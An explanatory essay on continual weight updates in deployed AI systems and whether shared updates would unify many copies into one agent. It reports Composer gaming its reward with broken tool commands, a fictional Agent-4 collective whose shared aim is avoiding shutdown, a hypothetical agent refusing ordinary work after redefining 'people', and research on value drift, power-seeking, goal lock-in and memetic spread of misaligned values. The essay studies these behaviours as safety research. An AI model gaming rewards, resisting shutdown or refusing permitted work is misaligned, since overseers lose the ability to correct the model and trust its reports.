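# Continuous weight updates in deployed AI systems, and whether they preserve identity and context across tasks

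## How a deployed AI system can go on learning, and what keeping one identity would mean

An online weight update changes the weights of a deployed AI system using data from its use. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that determine how it responds to an input. In nearly all language models in use today, the weights stay fixed from release until the developer issues a new version. Some researchers and companies now build systems whose weights change during use. If such a system did many kinds of work for many people at once, it might become a single agent with one memory and steady aims. It might also lose earlier knowledge, drift away from what its developer tested, or split into versions with different knowledge and behavior.

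### Weights, training and release

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a weight that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start as random numbers. Training adjusts them little by little until the network responds to its inputs in a useful way, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes. A language model first trains on text for a long time. A shorter stage, often guided by people's judgments of its answers, then shapes its manner and what it refuses to do. The developer then saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one moment, and runs many copies of it. Each running copy, or instance, works on one conversation or task.

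From then on, praise or correction in a chat does not change the weights. An instance can use a correction only while the words remain in its context window, the text a model can read at once while producing an answer. Apparent memory between chats comes from a separate database of notes, which the product's software copies back into the window. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that learn without retraining, attributes the prevalence of frozen weights to the cost and complexity of continual updates. Transformer adds the safety concern that malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist if every piece of feedback changed it.

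### The update rule

Training, before release or after it, repeats one step a great many times:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is the full list of weights, billions of numbers in a large model, and t counts the updates. L is the loss, a single number that measures how bad the model's outputs were on some batch of data. The gradient, ∇L, has one entry for each weight, which is the rate at which L would rise if that weight increased slightly. The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the step size, and the minus sign moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. If a weight is 0.500, its gradient entry is 2 and η is 0.001, the new value is 0.498. Practical systems usually rescale the gradient first, but the idea is the same.

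In this formula, the past affects the update only through θ(t). An old ability survives an update if the step doesn't disturb the weights it depends on, or if the designers added something to the training to protect it. The choice of L therefore matters a great deal, but a deployed system has no set of correct answers from which to compute it, so the developer has to build L from whatever users and the environment supply.

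Corrections are one source. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the example of a user who wants YES or NO to the question whether water is wet. The model answers yes and adds a needless phrase, and the user complains. The method then runs the model over its own answer again with the complaint in view, and compares two probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word):

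A(i) = log [ π(y(i) | x, o, y(<i)) / π(y(i) | x, y(<i)) ]

In this expression, π is the probability that the model assigns, y(i) is the i-th token of the answer, y(<i) is the part of the answer before it, x is the conversation so far and o is the user's complaint. A(i) is negative where the complaint makes a token less likely, as with the needless phrase, and the update then lowers the probability of that token in future. The method doesn't need anyone to score the answer, but it can teach the model only what the model already infers from the complaint.

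Ratings give a cruder signal. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, a score that training is meant to increase. Task outcomes can also serve as a reward. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) used a program to check whether an agent (a model that acts over several steps) had followed its instructions, and trained on the result. Their update rule has a plus sign because it maximises an objective, while the version above minimises a loss. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the software company Cursor turn users' responses to the coding model Composer into rewards. They track, among other results, whether an edit stays in the customer's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied message afterwards.

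### How often the weights change

The algorithm of Kleine Buening and colleagues can update the model as soon as the user's next message arrives. Fallah and colleagues run training while the system works. Once enough examples have accumulated, the system trains an adapter, a small set of weights added to a fixed main model, and loads it into the running server. Jackson and colleagues can release a new checkpoint about every five hours. They collect billions of tokens for each batch because the signal from users is noisy. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) updated small models less often, training them each night on the tasks they had done that day.

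Periodic retraining differs from continuous updating. The GPT-4o update drew on users' ratings, but the weights stayed fixed between releases, and the developer had time to test each version before most people used it. Longer intervals between updates allow more testing. Cursor runs every candidate through automated tests and deploys it only if they show no significant regression. Updating after every message would leave almost no time for such tests.

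### Where a lasting change can sit

Weight updates are only one way for a system to learn in service. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a set of tests for agents in professional work, expresses the general case as

(θ(n+1), s(n+1)) = U(θ(n), s(n), e(n))

where s is everything the system retains outside its weights, e is the experience available for learning, U is the procedure that turns experience into change, and n counts the updates. With frozen weights, θ stays the same and only s moves. Continual learning, then, is persistent change during deployment, in θ or in s or in both, that adds abilities without destroying old ones. The last condition separates it from online learning, which means only that predictions, feedback and updates alternate as data arrive. A system that mastered each day's work and lost the previous day's would be learning online and failing at continual learning. All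 17 configurations in the exam had frozen weights and carried their experience in s; the best of them cleared 47.7% of the levels.

A persistent change can sit in any of five places:

- The weights themselves, either all of them or an adapter.
- The context window, if a session runs for weeks or the software carries old transcripts into new ones.
- Memory banks: notes, records and past cases that the software searches and copies into the window when they seem relevant.
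- The surrounding software, which calls the model and decides when it plans, acts or checks its work. Somebody, or the agent itself, can add a checking step that every later task then goes through.
- Tools, such as a script that an agent writes once and can call again.

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) covers a similar range, from model parameters to databases and serving software, and *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) treats memory and stored skills as carriers of learning in their own right. Some of these places are easier to inspect than others. An administrator can read a note and delete it, but can't read a change spread over millions of weights as text.

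Each kind of memory can also be individual or shared. An adapter may be private to one user, while a new checkpoint may go to every customer, and notes may belong to one instance or to all of them. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes an early case of sharing, in which a group of coding agents works from a common instruction file. Sharing spreads mistakes as well as knowledge. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a rule for repairing one kind of programming error may later enter the instructions for unrelated tasks through a common memory. Similarly, a user's correction disappears with the context window unless it is made permanent, and then it may affect cases the user never had in mind. A learned change therefore needs a scope, a set of conditions under which it applies, and *Different Feedback, Different Updates*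 (2026) treats this as the central problem of learning from users.

### Four properties of a coherent identity

Identity here means that a system's memories, character and goals persist over time and across its instances. A tester can break this down into four properties and check each separately, since the whole is too much to measure at once.

Retained knowledge is what the system can still use after the original text has left its context window. Fallah and colleagues measure its loss by taking the best score the system has reached on an earlier block of tasks since training on that block, then subtracting the final checkpoint's score on the same block. Stable character concerns the system's values and manner. One can test it by giving the same prompts to the current weights and a reference checkpoint and looking for drift, a gradual movement of behaviour away from the reference.

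Goals are unified if the system's choices follow the same priorities in all its work. A tester could build the same trade-off, such as speed against accuracy, into several different jobs and check whether the system settles it the same way each time. Agreement between instances is how closely copies match when they answer the same question at the same moment. It can't require identical answers, because models normally pick each token partly by chance. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) ran 16 parallel attempts at each task with identical weights and identical retained experience, and on one software repair 8 of the 16 succeeded. It therefore makes sense to compare two groups of instances by their success rates and the spread of their answers.

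A system can easily have one of these properties without the others. An ordinary model with fixed weights and no notes has a stable character but retains nothing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that refusals and other safety training are stored in the same weights as everything else, so a system could lose caution as it gains knowledge. A released product's character can also change. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* recounts that the company focused too much on short-term feedback when adjusting the model's default personality, which made the model flattering and too agreeable. Copies of that checkpoint could still be consistent with one another, since they all had the same fault.

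Cursor's experience with Composer is relevant to whether a model keeps its goals. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to a tool. Because those attempts were never penalised, the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. All instances of such a checkpoint would share the habit. Their programming skill might be intact, but on those tasks the behaviour protected the model's score instead of helping with the customer's job. The developers fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Copies with the same goal can also disagree because each has read different files.

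A system can also change completely through small daily changes. Psychological continuity, which the philosopher Derek Parfit put at the centre of personal identity, is a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and traits, and the two ends of that chain can have almost nothing in common. A system that lost a random 1% of its dispositions each night would have about 2.5% of the original ones left after a year. Comparing it with the previous day's checkpoint would miss this, so the comparison has to be with a fixed checkpoint. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls updates "unbounded" if they let a system move arbitrarily far from the checkpoint its developer tested.

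### One assistant, three jobs

Suppose a firm uses one assistant for its accounts, its code and its staff training. On day 3 the accounts team tells it that meal claims above £40 now need a manager's approval. On day 9 the programmers show it the command that runs their tests. On day 17 the trainers ask it to use short sentences and no jargon. On day 30 the trainers want a quiz on expense claims, and the instance that writes it could draw on the following.

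| Arrangement | Expenses rule | Test command | Plain style |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Fixed weights, no memory | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| (b) Fixed weights with notes | Known if the software finds the note | Known if the software finds the note | Known if the software finds the note |
| (c) Separate weights for each team | Unknown; only the accounts version met it | Unknown; only the code version met it | Probably known |
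| (d) One set of weights, updated nightly from all three | Known if the lesson took hold and lasted | Known if the lesson took hold and lasted | Known if the lesson took hold and lasted |

Under (a), the assistant is as competent on day 30 as it was on day 1, but it has learned nothing about the firm. Unless the trainer types the rule into the request, the quiz will read well but give the wrong limit or leave it out.

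Notes help only if somebody recorded the relevant information and the instance doing the task can read it. If each team has its own file, the trainers' instance doesn't have the £40 rule. A common file gives the assistant global context, meaning information from all its tasks while it works on any one of them, but it may then apply the request for short sentences to the annual accounts. Experience kept as text can help a lot. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested a model with 9 billion weights on 109 tasks from four environments, such as one code repository or one database. On average, it succeeded in 28.8% of attempts without any memory, 49.4% with transcripts of its own earlier attempts in the context window, 37.0% with weight updates alone, and 51.6% with both. But the ranking depends on the task. When Fallah and colleagues trained a model to resist an adversary who kept changing tactics, weight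 updates did far better than examples in context. Each stream of tasks in these experiments also came from one environment or was of one type, so neither experiment shows what happens when accounts, code and teaching share a memory.

Separate weights keep each team's lessons from interfering with the others', but they leave the firm with three assistants under one name. By day 30 the assistants may differ in manner as well as knowledge, and the same question about expenses will get different answers in different departments. There is commercial interest in such specialisation, and Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. Evidence from predictive maintenance, a much narrower field, favours a common model. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) used five years of Bosch data on 25 product configurations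 to compare continual updating with several alternatives, including a separate model for each configuration. Continual methods cut the cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives. However, a maintenance predictor has no character to preserve, and its 25 tasks are far more alike than bookkeeping and teaching are.

Of the four arrangements, only (d) could bring the £40 rule to the quiz through the weights, with no note for anyone to find. Every instance would also start the morning from the same checkpoint. But the day 3 correction has to be included in that night's loss and then survive nearly four weeks of further updates. In Kongsilp's experiments, each night's training replayed only the 150 most recent examples, so older ones were no longer replayed as new ones came in. Kongsilp also suspects that unbalanced lessons narrow a model's skills. The firm would soon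 have this problem if its programmers produced nine-tenths of the usable feedback, since L would then measure little besides programming. Whatever passes the expenses rule from accounts to the trainers could also pass on payroll data.

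## The view that shared weight updates would turn many copies into one agent

In the example of the firm, the arrangement closest to a single assistant was one set of weights, updated nightly from all three departments. Some AI researchers and forecasters expect the same arrangement on a far larger scale. Millions of copies would work in different places, one training process would update the weights with what they learned, and every copy would receive the new weights. The copies would then share so much knowledge, and affect one another so directly, that it would make sense to treat them as one agent.

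### How copies could learn together

Suppose the firm's assistant runs as three instances on Monday, one in each department, and all three start from the same weights. In the evening, the training software works out from each instance's experience how the weights should change. It averages the three changes, adds the average to the old weights and loads the result into every instance. On Tuesday the trainers' instance starts with what the accounts team taught its own instance about expenses. For N instances the update is

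θ(t+1) = θ(t) + (1/N) [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(N)]

where Δ(i) is the change that the software computed from the experience of instance i. The gradient of an average loss equals the average of the separate gradients. So if each Δ(i) is a single gradient step from the same starting weights, the result is identical to the update from a single instance that had gathered all N sets of experience itself. The match becomes approximate when copies take many steps of their own before merging.

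The neural-network researcher and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, traces this ability to digital hardware. Different digital computers can run exactly the same model, so a weight change computed on one works on all the others. An analog computer that exploits the quirks of its own circuits, as a brain does, stores knowledge in a form that works nowhere else. Another system can learn that knowledge only by imitating the analog computer's outputs, which Hinton calls slow and painful. In an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he estimated that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their changes. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, so sending that much information as text would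 take about 60 billion tokens. A trillion bits is the channel's capacity, however, and much of what the copies exchange may be noise or repetition.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who credits Hinton with the argument, estimated how fast such a system could learn. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), he imagines a chatbot whose copies send their gradient updates to a central server, which averages them and applies the average to every copy. He gives two reasons to expect about a million copies learning in parallel. First, a developer able to train a model of the kind he forecasts for 2030 would have enough hardware to run some 1.5 million copies at human speed. Second, a service with 250 million daily users, roughly 20 times ChatGPT's number in January 2023, would produce about a million person-days of conversation each day. The system would then gain a million days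 of experience every day, which he rounds to 2,500 years.

This works only if a single update can make good use of so much data. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of the true gradient, and larger batches reduce the noise. Beyond the critical batch size, more examples hardly improve the estimate. Developers already train with batch sizes in the millions, so Steinhardt expects little of the data's value to be lost.

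Ordinary training provides the best evidence that the mechanism works. Many machines process different data at once and combine their results, and Hinton gives this as the reason that GPT-4 and Gemini could learn thousands of times more than any one person. But the developer chooses the data there and shuffles it so that every machine gets a similar mixture. Deployed copies in an accounts office and a classroom would see very different data, and nobody would have checked most of it. The figure of 2,500 years also counts hours of experience, not new information, and a million conversations about cover letters would repeat much of the same information.

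### Patel's case for learning on the job

In a June 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued that the fundamental problem with language models was that they don't get better over time as people do. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated their work at 5 out of 10. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and adjusting, but the models had no comparable way to improve. Patel compared the usual method of correcting them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one, who then has to play the piece without practice.

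Models do learn within a session. After Patel had rewritten a few paragraphs of a draft, the model's suggestions for the next ones improved, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Summaries preserved only part of it. A coding assistant would sometimes undo an optimisation it had worked out with him, because the summary left out the reason for it. He saw an even chance that an AI would learn any white-collar job as well as a human by 2032. His test was whether an AI video editor would, after six months, understand a channel and its audience as deeply as a person would.

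Patel argues that models that learned on the job could combine what all their copies had learned, whereas a person who learns a trade can't copy the skill into anyone else. In effect, a single AI would be learning every job in the economy. Patel thinks such a system might quickly become a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, without any further advance in algorithms.

At the time he saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into existing models. Cursor's frequent updates to Composer are now a limited example of it. But Composer does only one kind of work, so we can't tell from its record whether lessons from every kind of job would fit into one model.

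Patel's later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes an arrangement that the researcher Beren Millidge suggested to him. Agents do jobs and bring what they learn back to a "hive mind" model, which absorbs it in batches through distillation, a method that trains one model to reproduce what others can do. The agents may be specialists that share a core of reasoning ability, each with the added knowledge its job requires. An agent could then lack most of the central model's knowledge, which would make the group less unified than Hinton's identical copies.

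Patel also expects diminishing returns from adding copies. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. If he is right, Steinhardt's estimate overstates the benefit, at least within one occupation. Pooling would then help mainly when copies work in different occupations, where their lessons are also hardest to combine.

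### Agent-2 and Agent-4

Daily weight updates are central to *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the story's January 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that never finishes training. Each day, the company replaces the model's weights with a version trained on data that the previous day's version generated. By March, three datacentres full of Agent-2 copies are producing training data and two more are updating the weights.

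Agent-2 learns mostly from games, coding challenges, research tasks and recordings of paid workers. OpenBrain hasn't released it to the public, so it isn't yet learning on the job for customers. In a comment under the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, one of the scenario's authors wrote that the company would move toward this by adding a round of training every week and later every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work, until a more elegant method replaced this makeshift one. The commenter put even odds on flexible online learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because AI systems able to write all of a company's code would speed up the research.

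The next model, Agent-3, also has long-term memory, stored as vectors (lists of numbers) instead of text. Some of its memory banks last for one task, and others serve all agents that work for the same person or company, or do the same type of job. OpenBrain trains it on exercises that score a thousand copies on the research progress they make together. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of its successor, Agent-4, run at about 50 times human thinking speed. OpenBrain's staff now say "Agent-4 thinks that" when they mean the whole collective. The copies share drives, which the AI Futures Project roughly summarises as continuing AI research, growing in knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown.

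AI 2027 is fiction written to make a forecast concrete, and it stresses how uncertain that forecast is, so it isn't evidence that weight updates unify copies. In the story, OpenBrain's copies have the same weights, share memory banks, and practice tasks that are scored as a group. Each of these could separately help unify the copies, and a real company might adopt any one without the others.

### One shared base or separate layers

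Critics of the scenario doubt that a company would want to build something like Agent-4. Customers and engineers value reproducibility, which is hard to offer if the system's programming ability changes from week to week. A system that improves at one task may also get worse at another. This can happen even without a weight update, because a new entry in a searchable memory can push an older, more useful one out of the results. The critics therefore expect developers to add layers of skill to a common model, as engineers do with software, and to combine them differently for different jobs. The copies would then share a lot without being one model.

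Specialisation gives them a further argument. A model trained only on DNA sequences will probably predict DNA better than a model of the same size trained on computer code as well. Specialist models have different weights, so an update computed for one may not suit another.

Defenders of the scenario answer the point about reproducibility by proposing that companies keep old checkpoints, as programmers keep old versions of their code. They also think competition would push companies to accept the inconvenience. They expect some copies to run without memory, but at least one large group to learn continually and be given the company's most important research. They accept that teams and projects might have their own memory, but think the best performance would come from a large, mostly common base of memories and skills, synchronised every month or every few weeks even before AI systems do all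 the research themselves.

Both sides predict a common base with separate layers on top, but they disagree about how large the base would be and how often it would change. Old checkpoints help engineers reproduce faults, but they don't help a customer whose assistant behaves differently this week. A company using its own models for research, as in *AI 2027*'s account of Agent-4, has no outside customers to upset. Merging therefore seems likely to be more common inside AI companies than in the products they sell.

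The two sides disagree partly about how intelligence improves. If progress depends on variety and selection, as it does in evolution and in markets, then merging everything into one mind removes the alternatives to select from. If a capable system can find its own improvements, variety matters less and there is more reason to merge. Neither side has offered an experiment that would decide this, and the critics themselves suspect that general intuitions like these determine people's views.

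### From shared weights to shared goals

Instances of the same model already have identical weights today. They tend to have the same manner and refuse the same requests, and in that sense share a character. But they have no information about each other's work unless notes supply it.

Shared updates would let each instance use what the others had learned up to the last update. They would also create a causal link between copies, since a correction to one instance today could change how all of them behave tomorrow. The updates wouldn't cover what the other instances had done since the last one, and they wouldn't necessarily give an instance memories of events. The trainers' instance might apply the £40 rule correctly without being able to say who introduced it or when.

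Copies that share weights can still have opposing goals. When two copies of a chess program play each other, each selects moves to beat the other. Similarly, one instance of a language model could negotiate for a buyer and another for the seller. Averaging what the two learned would make both better at negotiating, but they would still be on opposite sides. The weights determine how an instance responds to its context, and the context can give each instance a different job.

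Copies would work towards the same end if their weights gave them a goal about a common outcome, beyond their individual tasks. AI Futures Project attributes both task-specific and shared goals to Agent-4. Each copy's drive to improve the code it is working on applies to a different piece of software, while all 300,000 copies would share the aim of keeping Agent-4 from being shut down. But a model with fixed weights could also have a shared aim, if its original training produced one. Shared updates would add the means to act on it, because copies with common knowledge could agree on a plan and carry it out in different places.

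Averaging the updates doesn't by itself reward cooperation. Each update comes from one instance's success at its own job, so training makes the average instance better at its own job. An instance that lowered its own score to help another would not be rewarded for it. A developer who wanted copies to pursue a joint result would have to score the group, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3. Group scoring is therefore a more direct way to create a collective goal than merging weights, and it doesn't require learning after release.

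### What the view requires

Even the more modest claim, that updates would give all copies common knowledge, depends on several things. The first is a reliable way to tell good work from bad. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards, could do much the same. Current models judge their own work less reliably than people do when training pushes against those judgements, and they learn less from each example. Greenblatt considers these differences of degree and expects them to shrink. He adds that if efficient learning needs a great deal of computation, the rapid rise to superintelligence that Patel describes might be slower.

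Having many copies can make up for slow learning only on tasks the copies can practise many times. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* supposes that an AI collective needs a thousand times more data than a person. With tens of thousands of copies gathering data, the collective could still learn a new job faster than a person would. But it couldn't learn to win a war this way, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars. Lawsuits, mergers and other events that are rare for a firm pose a milder version of the same problem.

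Averaging can also dilute rare lessons. If one instance in a million encounters a new rule, a plain average gives its proposed change a weight of one millionth. The training software can give unusual lessons more weight, but it must then distinguish valuable exceptions from errors and lies. The new lessons also must not displace what the model had already learned.

How often copies need to synchronise depends on how fast they work. At 50 times human speed, an instance of Agent-4 does about seven weeks' worth of thinking between daily updates. That schedule would keep assistants working at human speed fairly close together, but faster copies could diverge considerably and end up working from quite different information.

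Finally, the knowledge has to be worth sharing. Patel himself stresses that most jobs depend heavily on skills and context particular to one company. If the vendor trained the firm's £40 limit on meal claims into weights that every customer used, the assistant could give other companies the wrong limit. The shared model would have to learn to find and apply any firm's expenses policy, while each firm's rules stayed in a separate adapter or in written notes.

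## The view that learning on the job would change the system's goals

Some AI safety researchers think that learning could give the copies a common aim as well as common knowledge, and that this aim might not be the one their developer intended. They think this could happen even if the original training succeeded and the system behaved well when it was released. In their view, learning could unify a system's goals while making its character less stable.

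### How new beliefs redirect old values

An agent's actions depend on its beliefs about its situation as well as its values. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) gives the example of a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killed animals. The child may have cared about animals all along, and the new fact changed how they acted on that care.

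Suppose a developer has trained an agent to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. While working, the agent concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and it stores that conclusion. Nobody has edited the three values, but they now cover many more beings. If a customer asked this agent to plan a slaughterhouse's schedule or delete an old AI model, it might refuse because the job would harm "people" in this wider sense.

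Herd thinks such beliefs would be hard to block because the agent acquires them in the same way as useful ones. The memory that stores which folder to use for a weekly report can also store a belief about who counts as a person, whether that memory consists of written notes or weights.

Beliefs clearly affect how values apply, but it is uncertain how often an agent would reach, and keep, a belief that matters this much. Herd offers only what he calls noisy early signals. Some ChatGPT conversations have produced a persona named Nova that claims to be self-aware and to want to survive, and people have speculated that the product's memory feature contributes to this. Models left to talk to each other at length have reportedly plotted a revolution. Herd had not reproduced the reported behavior, and a model playing a role would write much the same things, so these reports are weak evidence of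 a lasting change in goals.

### Work as a training phase that nobody planned

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of essays by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, describes three ways that learning on the job could change a system's goals. Herd is one of the seven authors, so the series develops his argument but is not independent support for it.

One way the system's goals could change is through the work it does. Before release, a developer chooses the training tasks, removes those that reward bad conduct and mixes in examples of good conduct, but after release customers choose the tasks. If the weights keep changing, each job also trains the system to succeed at that job. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this with human careers. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and people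 who work in sales often get better at manipulating others. If the loss measures only completed sales, an update will reinforce a sale made by pressure as strongly as one made honestly.

What a system learns on the job may also change how it behaves elsewhere. Researchers have found that training a model on one narrow fault can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. A developer can check the data it selects for examples that might cause this, but deployment data arrives without that check.

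Part of this already happened when a training flaw taught Composer to issue broken commands, although only in certain tasks. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. That reward is dubious, but the essay doesn't report that the agent became dishonest in other work. The claim that a bad incentive in one job would change a system's values more generally during deployment still rests on argument.

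Greater knowledge can be mistaken for a change of goals. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns for six months from its users, including security researchers who discuss software flaws for legitimate reasons. It learns more about how to exploit those flaws, so its safety test results are out of date, but its goals could be exactly the same.

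This route doesn't by itself produce a unified agent either. If the firm's programmers reward speed and its accountants reward accuracy, the assistant may learn to favor speed in code and accuracy in ledgers, which would leave it with a collection of tendencies tied to particular settings.

The main reply is that character training may last. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is cautiously optimistic that better methods will make a model's character hard to override, even under heavy further training. A company could also add a small amount of character training before each day's redeployment, on a schedule like Cursor's, to counter what the model had learned from that day's work. But the developer would have to guess which lessons needed correcting, and many existing techniques assume a single static base model, as Chan points out in *In-context learning can mitigate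 catastrophic forgetting*, a 2026 conference talk.

### From many values to a few

Reflection could unify an agent's values, though the pressure of separate jobs does not. Richard Ngo calls this process value systematization in his 2023 essay of that name, and defines it as an agent "learning to represent its previous values as examples or special cases" of simpler and broader ones. Something similar happened in physics when Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. In ethics, Ngo's main example is utilitarianism, which begins from ordinary moral intuitions and replaces most of them with a single concern for welfare.

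In this process, simplicity favours a few broad values that give clear answers everywhere, while what Ngo calls conservatism favours keeping the values one already has. Someone who gives simplicity enough weight may start out valuing honesty for its own sake, become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and begin to lie when lying is useful.

Ngo suggests several ways an AI system's goals might change. Obedience and human morality might merge into a goal of doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. A drive to appear trustworthy and form emotional bonds with people might become a drive to gain influence over them. Curiosity and a liking for new tools might become a desire for power.

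Such changes can build up through weight updates. Suppose an agent faces a conflict between two values and reasons its way to a compromise. If the next update trains the model on that reasoning, later instances start from the compromise and can simplify further. Written notes could also pass the compromise on to later instances.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists several things that could lead an agent to examine its values. The agent may find that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict and rank one above the other. It may meet a situation so new that human preferences give no clear instruction. Developers may also ask for reflection, as Anthropic does in the document that sets out the character of its Claude models. Anthropic hopes that Claude will, after careful thought, come to endorse its core values as its own.

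The remaining trigger is a change in the agent's basic picture of the world. Parfit's view of personal identity led him to argue that there is no sharp boundary between your future self and other people, and that it makes no sense to care greatly about your future self and not at all about them. An AI system that valued conscious welfare and then decided that consciousness didn't exist might redirect its concern, or might conclude that nothing mattered.

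Herd's later essay, *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, adds a more mundane reason. Developers train agents on long tasks, where an agent must often ask why it is pursuing a subgoal. The answer is usually a larger subgoal, until the agent reaches the user's request. It could then ask why it is pursuing that request. Training penalises agents for abandoning their tasks, but only enough to prevent this during training, and agents may encounter stronger reasons to reconsider in deployment.

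### Would an agent really give up its old values?

A commenter on *Value systematization* doubts that learning on the job would change a system's goals. If an agent values X, Y and Z, and discovers a simpler value W that would generate all three, it can use W only as a tool for making complicated decisions and check the results against X, Y and Z. Ngo replies that the old values are often too vague to check against. An agent with two conflicting rules has no procedure for choosing between them, and may not know exactly what counts as lying. The commenter answers that people with conflicting rules do still act: they hesitate, then follow the stronger one. Another participant suggests that an agent could make its values more detailed by adding an exception for each conflict, as chess players do when experience teaches them the limits of a principle.

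The first commenter argues that human values change because they come from a learning process that never stops, so a person who reasons every day in terms of W can forget that W was a shortcut. Ngo accepts that this is probably part of the explanation. If it is a large part, continuous weight updates matter a great deal to whether a system keeps its goals. A model with fixed weights could use a shortcut for years and still have its original values to check it against, but a model that trained every night on its own decisions might gradually lose those values.

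Ngo agrees that the idea is very speculative, and he thinks AI systems may systematize their values much less than people do. He also describes the opposite process, value concretization. If a model has the goal of gaining resources in general and is then trained only on tasks where money is the only resource, its goal may narrow to gaining money. An agent's goals could therefore become narrower through specialised work and broader through reflection.

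In *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, another essay in the 2026 series, Herd takes two further objections seriously. Agents may reflect only on their strategies, not on their highest goals, or good starting values may survive reflection. Herd is less confident about the second. A kind ten-year-old rarely becomes a cruel adult, but he attributes this partly to brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward that keep working as the child grows up, which language models lack.

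Reflection can also improve values, as it has when people have extended their concern to strangers and animals. Developers might steer an agent's reflection, particularly if the agent has to reason and store its memories in ordinary language that others can check. But a developer who wants only changes that people endorse has to decide which people, and nobody knows what those people will be asked to endorse until the agent reaches its conclusions.

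### Unified, stable and different

Reflection might also fix the new goals in place. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* describes an agent with several open-ended goals that realises they compete for its time. It could fail at any of them if its priorities later changed, so it has a reason to rank them and prevent its future self from changing the ranking. Herd once hoped that agents would lock in the goals their developers had given them, but he now thinks this unlikely by default, since an agent about to fix its goals has good reason to examine first which of them matter most.

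An agent that had reflected in this way would have the unity that the optimists expect, but with goals they had not planned for. It would do well on several tests of a single identity. If the firm's assistant had reduced its values to one priority, it would settle the trade-off between speed and accuracy the same way in every department. Its instances would agree, and this month's checkpoint would behave like last month's. Comparing it with the checkpoint the developer originally tested might reveal the change, but it might not, because, as Ngo points out, an agent with new goals might keep behaving well as a means to them, at least until it was in a position to do otherwise.

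Direct evidence is scarce. As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiment on what happens when a model reasons at length about its highest goals. The closest was a 2024 study by Lucassen and colleagues, which tested whether GPT-4-era models moved sensibly from a subgoal to the goal above it. In Herd's session with Claude Opus 4.1, the model brought up the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. That is only one conversation, and the idea is common enough in writing about AI that a model could repeat it without acting on it.

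*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* proposes more informative tests. Researchers could train a model to pursue one goal in some settings and a conflicting goal in others, then observe how it resolves the conflict in a situation where both goals apply. They could also let a model revise a list of principles, pass the revised list to a fresh instance, and repeat until an instance makes no changes. If very different starting lists led to similar final lists, a model's final values would depend less on the ones its developer wrote down.

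### Values that help themselves spread

The third route is memetic spread, in which a value passes from one instance to another as an idea passes between people. An indirect form already exists. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* reports Adele Lopez's account of "spiral personas", chatbot characters that encourage users to summon them in new chats and to post the prompts that produce them. These characters rely on people to spread the text, which would be unnecessary if all instances shared a memory bank or weight update.

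In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen explains why some values should spread better than others. An instance that wants long-term influence has a reason to make future instances want the same thing, because they can continue its work, while an instance that likes short sentences has no such reason. Many values that motivate their own spread are also dangerous, because gaining power helps achieve them.

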